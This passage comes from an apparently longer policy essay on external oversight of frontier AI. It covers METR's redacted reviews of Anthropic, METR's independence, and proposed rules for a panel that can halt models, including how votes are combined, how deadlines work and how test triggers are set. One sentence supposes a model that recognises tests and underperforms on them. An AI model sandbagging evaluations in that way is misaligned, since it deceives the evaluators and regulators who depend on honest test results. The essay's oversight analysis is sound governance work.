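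METR's study of research acceleration, which had begun in August, shows how much that power matters. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of the training process and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

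Anthropic's redactions included METR's analysis of what might slow further acceleration. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The lack of redactions in the earlier reviews doesn't make them more transparent, because METR had seen less secret material and had less to remove. The public learned more from the redacted November study than it would have from a complete account of a shallower one. But readers can't check much of the November study themselves, as they could with a shallower review, and have to trust METR.

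McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is also a safety argument, since a report on dangerous acceleration shouldn't help competitors accelerate. It is much less convincing as a reason to keep the evidence from a small group of outside experts bound to secrecy.

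As another check, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway, under its own agreements with Anthropic.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded flatly that it is not.

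Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with comparable ties to a client would probably have to turn down the audit.

The financial objection is more complicated. METR accepts no cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive is married to Anthropic's president and now works at the company. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

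METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The acceleration study used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, which was enough to challenge Anthropic's figures but not to monitor the company's daily work.

The best evidence against the charge of bias is METR's own conclusions. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, criticised its case on misalignment in October and found in November that the July models had plausibly crossed a line that Anthropic had placed just beyond them. But all three reviews also agreed that the risk was low, so METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning without rejecting the conclusion that mattered most to the company. That record is consistent with both honest agreement and reluctance to lose access. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Gyges has shown that METR could be captured, but not that Anthropic's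 interests changed a verdict.

The objection that Gyges ranks last may be the strongest. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't expel its regulator. METR's independence therefore depends partly on Anthropic's wish to look accountable, which could weaken when a finding would harm the company most. More distant reviewers wouldn't solve this if Anthropic could dismiss them too. Anthropic also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which makes it less dependent on METR's judgment, but it still decides who gets access.

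Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, and AI companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. Even an evaluator with no friends at Anthropic would have to rely heavily on personal judgment, so Cotra wants companies to make more of the evidence public.

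The redactions in November therefore make Gyges's objection more important. If other experts could read the evidence, they could catch bias in METR's interpretation, and METR's social ties would matter less. Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress demand the full study, which would give people whom Anthropic didn't choose a chance to check METR's conclusions. Congress would then have to find experts who could interpret the evidence and keep it secret.

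## Rules for a panel and the evidence for each

A panel would still need rules even if a developer didn't choose its experts. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. But according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year, such proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. A law could assign that judgment to a panel and set ten rules for running it.

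| Rule | Failure it targets | Where the evidence comes from | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms, several appointing bodies, removal only for cause | Political appointment | US vaccine, peptide and nuclear cases | Weak |
| Disclosure and limits on financial ties | Regulatory capture | FDA votes | Moderate |
| Guaranteed access to models and data | Capture, delay | Davis-Besse, reviews of Anthropic | Moderate |
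| Questions written by outsiders | Capture | Aducanumab, Anthropic's staff survey | Weak to moderate |
| Private estimates before discussion | Herding, groupthink | Experiments, forecasting | Strong |
| Discussion that starts with unshared facts | Overlooked evidence | Experiments, FDA transcripts | Strong on the problem, weak on the cure |
| Simultaneous final votes with reasons | Herding | FDA before and after 2007 | Moderate |
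| Minority reports | Consensus pressure | IPCC | Weak |
| Deadline with a default rule | Delay | Fukushima, FDA deadlines | Strong on the problem, disputed on the cure |
| Later scoring of members | Overconfidence | Studies of professionals | Moderate |

No panel with the power to stop an AI model has yet worked under these rules. The rules on access and question-writing rest partly on evidence from AI companies. The other eight are extrapolated from other fields.

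### Choosing the members

Suppose nine members serve three-year terms and three of them leave each year. An official who fills every vacancy will have chosen a majority after two years. If the legislature, the regulator and a national academy of sciences each fill one of the three vacancies each year, none of them will choose more than three of the nine members. Several appointing bodies therefore protect the panel more than staggered terms do. But staggered terms let a new government appoint some members within a year, so that government can't justify dismissing the whole panel, as Kennedy did, by complaining that its predecessor appointed everyone.

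The evidence comes from a handful of American cases that drew attention because something went wrong, so it can't show how often such rules work. Schuett and colleagues found that experts generally wanted several parties to set AI thresholds, rather than companies or governments alone. That finding reports opinions about thresholds and doesn't test any way of choosing a panel.

A rule that members can be removed only for cause did not protect Hanson at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but it does give a dismissed member grounds to sue. The rule also forces the panel to keep a poor member until the term ends, which is a reason to prefer three-year terms to six-year ones in a field that changes this fast. If several bodies appoint the members, they may deadlock and leave the panel without a quorum, so members should stay on until their successors arrive, and each body should name an alternate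 in advance.

### Money and expertise

On FDA committees, members with ties only to the company under review showed bias, but those who also had other clients did not. This suggests limiting how much of a member's income comes from any one developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a similar limit for firms that audit AI companies. Other industries often cap the fees from one client at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total, but this may be too strict for AI because there are few frontier companies. The paper also proposes barring lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit and requiring people to wait before moving between auditors and developers.

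These limits shrink an already small pool of experts. Many frontier AI experts own shares in AI companies, and the person who best understands a model's training may have left its developer last month. Brundage and colleagues would let such a person do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor with no stake. A panel could similarly let her testify but not vote, though the voters might then struggle to tell whether her answers were complete. Limits on financial ties also don't address friendships like those between METR's staff and Anthropic's.

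A regulator could charge every large developer a fee and pay the panel from the total, so that no single company could cut off its income. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding wouldn't prevent a bias towards the industry as a whole, especially if panel members came to see the industry's growth as the source of their budget.

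### Access before the first meeting

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can only give the model tasks and read what it produces. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal workings, and with white-box access they can see all of them and retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces both missed crossings and false alarms, because evaluators can look for hidden abilities and repeat doubtful tests. Evaluators also need enough time, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

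Company documents are a poor substitute for direct checks. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers automated research by Claude Opus 4.6, reports that Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Brundage and colleagues warn that a short audit that takes a company's statements largely on trust can't detect undisclosed systems or practices that differ from the written policy. They estimate that such an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, while one that lasts months and checks the company's own tests would cost $1 million or more. Continuous access could cost several million dollars a year. These are loose estimates, and some of the people who made the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that would do the auditing.

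Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company can withdraw from a pledge, so the panel needs a legal right to models, records and staff. If a developer refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do. An AI panel would treat the missing evidence as a sign of danger. This rule would have helped at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where the regulator thought it needed proof that only a shutdown could provide.

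The main objection to letting evaluators retrain a frontier model or read its training records is that each additional person with this access could leak something valuable. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and a limit on what each evaluator can see. These measures would probably reduce the risk but would take up the developer's staff time. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

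### Who writes the question

The aducanumab committee never voted on the argument that the FDA used to approve the drug, and Anthropic's staff had no way to report a 40% chance in its survey. To avoid both problems, the regulator and the panel should write the question together, and the developer may correct factual errors but not choose the wording. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to choose their own measures and standards of success instead of checking the ones a company prefers.

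Panelists should estimate the probability that the model meets the written threshold. Elected officials, or a regulator who answers to them, should decide in advance what probability is high enough to require a halt. In setting that probability, they weigh missed crossings against false alarms, so the experts only have to judge the evidence.

Writing a precise question takes time, so officials should do most of it before there is a model to judge. As outsiders, they may still miss a danger that the developer's engineers would have asked about, so the panel should be free to add a question, provided it still answers the original one.

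### From private estimates to a final vote

Before the meeting, each member privately submits her probability that the capability has crossed the danger line, along with her reasons. She also writes down which result would change her mind, so that nobody can later request more study without saying what it is for. This takes little time. The experimental evidence for private estimates is stronger than for any other rule here, though most of the subjects were students or forecasters with public information. A single number can look more precise than the judgment behind it, so members could also give a range.

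Each member also lists the facts she thinks the others lack, and the meeting begins with those lists. In the earlier example of three evaluators who each held one decisive fact, all three facts came up 6% of the time. If such lists raised each fact's chance of being mentioned from 40% to 90%, all three would come up 73% of the time. The 90% is an assumption, because hidden-profile experiments show much more clearly how groups overlook facts than how to prevent it. The lists are also useless if members aren't allowed to share what they know, so everyone on the panel should work under the same confidentiality agreement.

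The chair speaks last, if at all. After the discussion, all members submit second estimates at the same time, and these are the panel's final vote. The FDA's experience supports simultaneous voting, although the agency changed several things at once in 2007.

### Nine estimates and a 25% trigger

Suppose nine panel members put the probability of a crossing at 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 70%. Officials consider a missed crossing three times as bad as a false alarm, so they require the developer to stop if the probability is above 25%. Whether the developer must stop depends on how the panel combines these estimates.

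| Method | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on whether a crossing is more likely than not | 2 of 9 say yes | Continue |
| Majority vote on whether the probability is above 25% | 4 of 9 say yes | Continue |
| Median | 20% | Continue |
| Mean | 29% | Stop |
| Mean without the highest and lowest estimates | 26% | Stop |
| Mean without the two highest and two lowest | 23% | Continue |

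All of these methods are respectable, so a chair who sees the estimates before picking a method can pick the verdict.

The mean suits this trigger best. If all nine members have seen the same evidence and nobody knows whose reading of it is right, giving each reading equal weight produces an overall probability of 29%. The median doesn't reflect how worried the most worried members are, and would stay at 20% even if the two highest estimates rose to 99%. The mean's weakness is that one member can move it a long way. If the member at 70% said 30% to please the developer, the mean would fall to 24%.

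Suppose the chair questions only the two highest members, and both lower their estimates to 20%. The mean falls to 19%, and the panel lets the developer continue. The two may have had good reasons, such as a test result both had misread, but the lowest members may have misread something too, and nobody asked them. Anthropic's follow-up with the five staff who gave worrying answers had the same flaw. If the chair had questioned only the two lowest members and they had moved to 20%, the mean would have risen to 32%.

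The panel has to decide how to combine estimates and treat outliers before anyone submits a number. A simple approach is to ask every member the same questions, take the mean of all the estimates, including outliers, and publish both rounds of estimates. Members who change their estimates should say which fact persuaded them.

### Names, reasons and dissent

Publishing each member's name and estimate shows who always favours the developer, but it also lets the developer see who voted against it. A legal right of access makes open voting safer because the developer can't shut out an evaluator for her vote, though it can still influence her future jobs and grants. As a compromise, the panel could publish the nine estimates and the reasons immediately and add the names a year later. This is untested, and on such a small panel colleagues would probably guess who wrote what.

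A panel shouldn't hide the individual estimates as well, because they show how much its members disagree, which may be the most important part of its answer. The Future of Life Institute asks seven experts to grade AI companies and publishes the averages and some of their comments, but keeps each expert's grades confidential. A reader who sees a C+ can't tell whether the seven agreed or were split between As and Ds.

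Officials appear to pay attention to the size of a majority. The review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* describes a study by Lavertu and Weimer in which approval was more likely and, in a separate analysis, faster when a larger share of votes were "yes". Better drugs also win larger majorities, so the votes may not have caused the whole difference.

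Every member should have to write half a page of reasons, so that a dissenter does nothing unusual by explaining herself. A right to dissent is not enough, since the IPCC's rules allow minority reports and hardly anyone writes one. Any two members should also be able to publish a longer minority report that the majority can't edit. Developers and their critics will quote whichever pages suit them, which may make the panel look weak. But a government that stops a model on a 29% probability will face that criticism anyway, and can answer it better if the disagreement is already public.

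### What deadlines do to decisions

A deadline prevents endless study, but it may also make the decision worse. In 1992, Congress gave the FDA six months to review priority drugs and twelve months, later ten, to review others. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals then clustered just before the deadline. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth.

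Among 337 new drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the second figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 32). FDA staff had complained in a 2003 survey that deadlines left too little time to consult advisers and finish labels. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, responded to an earlier version of the research by saying that the FDA wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*.

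The FDA also found mistakes in that earlier study. Carpenter corrected the figures and still found serious safety problems in 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, compared with 5% of 226 others (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). The original figures had been 14% and 3%.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered errors in the 2012 paper's data, allowed for other possible causes and found no robust or statistically significant link. Both sides had a stake in the result, since Nardinelli was an FDA economist and Carpenter was defending his own finding. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith, Nardinelli and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This evidence is weaker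 than it seems because the law also raised fees to pay for more reviewers, and better reviews at other times could have hidden the harm from rushed ones.

The best evidence that deadlines are a problem comes from ones with no legal force. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia issued almost 19% of their approvals in December. In the US and EU, which had data on side effects, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported side effects. These drugs were no more novel than others, and companies didn't seem to have timed their applications to arrive then. Cohen and colleagues think regulators were trying to finish pending work before the end of the year, and approved drugs rather than rejecting them because an approval counts as output, while nobody sees the harm that a rejection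 prevented. Faster approval may also have helped patients, so the extra side effects don't prove that the rush did more harm than good.

An AI panel under time pressure would probably also drift towards the answer that causes the least trouble that week, usually "not reached". Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which regulators review some rushed approvals again before they take effect. A panel could likewise hold any "not reached" verdict from the last three days before its deadline and ask for a third private estimate a week later.

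No study shows how long the panel should have. Twenty working days, with one extension of ten, seems a reasonable start. That is far longer than the week some evaluators have had, but much shorter than the three months or more that METR's latest reviews took. To finish in that time, the panel would have to begin while the developer is still training the model or using it internally. The twenty days should start only when the developer has handed over everything required, because otherwise the developer could use up the panel's time by handing material over late.

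### When the time runs out

If a model is released by default when the panel reaches no decision, the developer benefits from late documents and disputes over access. If the default is to halt, delay benefits anyone who wants the model stopped, including a competitor with a friend on the panel. Three members of a nine-person panel with a quorum of seven could then hold back a model by not attending.

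Private estimates collected before the panel meets give it a provisional answer to use if members stall. The rule could be that when the deadline passes, the mean of the members' latest estimates becomes the verdict. An alternate would supply the estimate for any member who hasn't given one. Nobody could then win by staying away or prolonging the discussion. But members who like the first estimates would have a reason to cut the discussion short, so the rule should also guarantee a minimum number of meeting hours.

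The panel still needs a default for when it has no usable answer, for example because the developer withheld data. The model should then stay at its current stage, whether internal testing or limited release, until the data arrive. This is hard on a developer with an honest reason for the delay, so a mediator could hear its case within days, and stronger safeguards could sometimes replace a halt. Making the default less burdensome also reduces what anyone gains by obstructing the panel or fighting over who sits on it.

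A legislature should make these duties compulsory. In the United States, people harmed by an agency's delay can sue only if the law requires the agency to act, rather than leaving the decision to its discretion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. Congress can also attach penalties to a missed deadline. But lawsuits take time too, so a default that applies automatically is worth more than a right to sue.

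A verdict of "not reached" should also expire. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the model, its safeguards or its use changes materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change counts as material, and a developer that updates its models every few weeks could have a panel reviewing them constantly. The panel could state in its verdict what change would require a new review, such as a ten-point rise in the score on a named test.

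### A score that stops the model first

A rule can combine a bright-line trigger with a panel. A test score above a set number halts the model at once, and the panel can only extend the halt or lift it on stated grounds. Because the model stays halted during any delay, the developer has a strong reason to provide evidence quickly. In a milder version, the score triggers a review and the model stays in use in the meantime. This is less disruptive when the score is wrong, but it restores the developer's incentive to delay.

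Suppose the test flags 90 of every 100 dangerous models and 30 of every 100 safe ones. The panel flags 90 of every 100 dangerous models and 20 of every 100 safe ones, and its errors are independent of the test's.

| Design | Missed crossings per 100 dangerous models | False alarms per 100 safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 10 | 30 |
| Panel alone | 10 | 20 |
| Test halts, panel can lift | 19 | 6 |
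| Either can halt | 1 | 44 |

A panel that can only lift halts nearly doubles missed crossings, because a dangerous model is missed if either the test or the panel gets it wrong. But it also removes most false alarms. If dangerous and safe models are equally common, this design has the lowest expected loss only when a missed crossing is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Above about 2.7 times, it is better to let either the test or the panel stop a model. If only one model in ten is dangerous, these figures rise to about 14 and 24, so the choice depends heavily on how common officials think dangerous models are.

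The panel's errors won't be independent of the test's. A model that recognises tests and underperforms may cause errors in both. The test may also become saturated and flag every new model, so that the panel routinely lifts halts. Officials would have to replace the test regularly, and the panel should be able to start a review when a low score looks suspicious.

The trigger's usefulness depends on the grounds on which a panel may lift a halt. Reasonable grounds are that the test was faulty, that the model had seen the answers in training, or that further tests show it lacks the ability. Commercial losses and competitors' progress should not count. They may be good reasons to accept a risk, but a named official should then accept it. If the panel can impose or lift a halt for any reason, the error rates are the panel's alone, and the test only determines what happens while members deliberate.

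There is no direct evidence on how such a design would work for AI. Most experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues thought that a company should disclose a breach publicly and inform key stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else the company should do.

### Keeping score

A panel can later check its members' estimates with the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where a crossing counts as 1 and no crossing as 0. Lower scores are better. If the model turns out to have crossed the threshold, a member who said 70% scores 0.09 and one who said 5% scores 0.90. The score also gives members some reason not to inflate or shrink their estimates to move the mean. A member who believes the probability is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, but 0.30 if she exaggerates to 60%.

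Crossings are rare and often disputed, so most of the scoring has to use smaller questions. Members could predict the results of ten tests before each review, and eight reviews would then give 80 scored predictions per person. In Colson and Cooke's comparison, weights based on such questions usually did better than equal weights. But someone who predicts test scores well may still be poor at judging what a thousand copies of a model could do together, so it would be prudent to show members their scores for a year or two before giving anyone extra weight.

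To detect false alarms, the regulator could pay evaluators to keep testing some halted models in secure conditions and report the results to the panel. That would keep possibly dangerous systems running longer, and developers would resent supporting models they can't sell.
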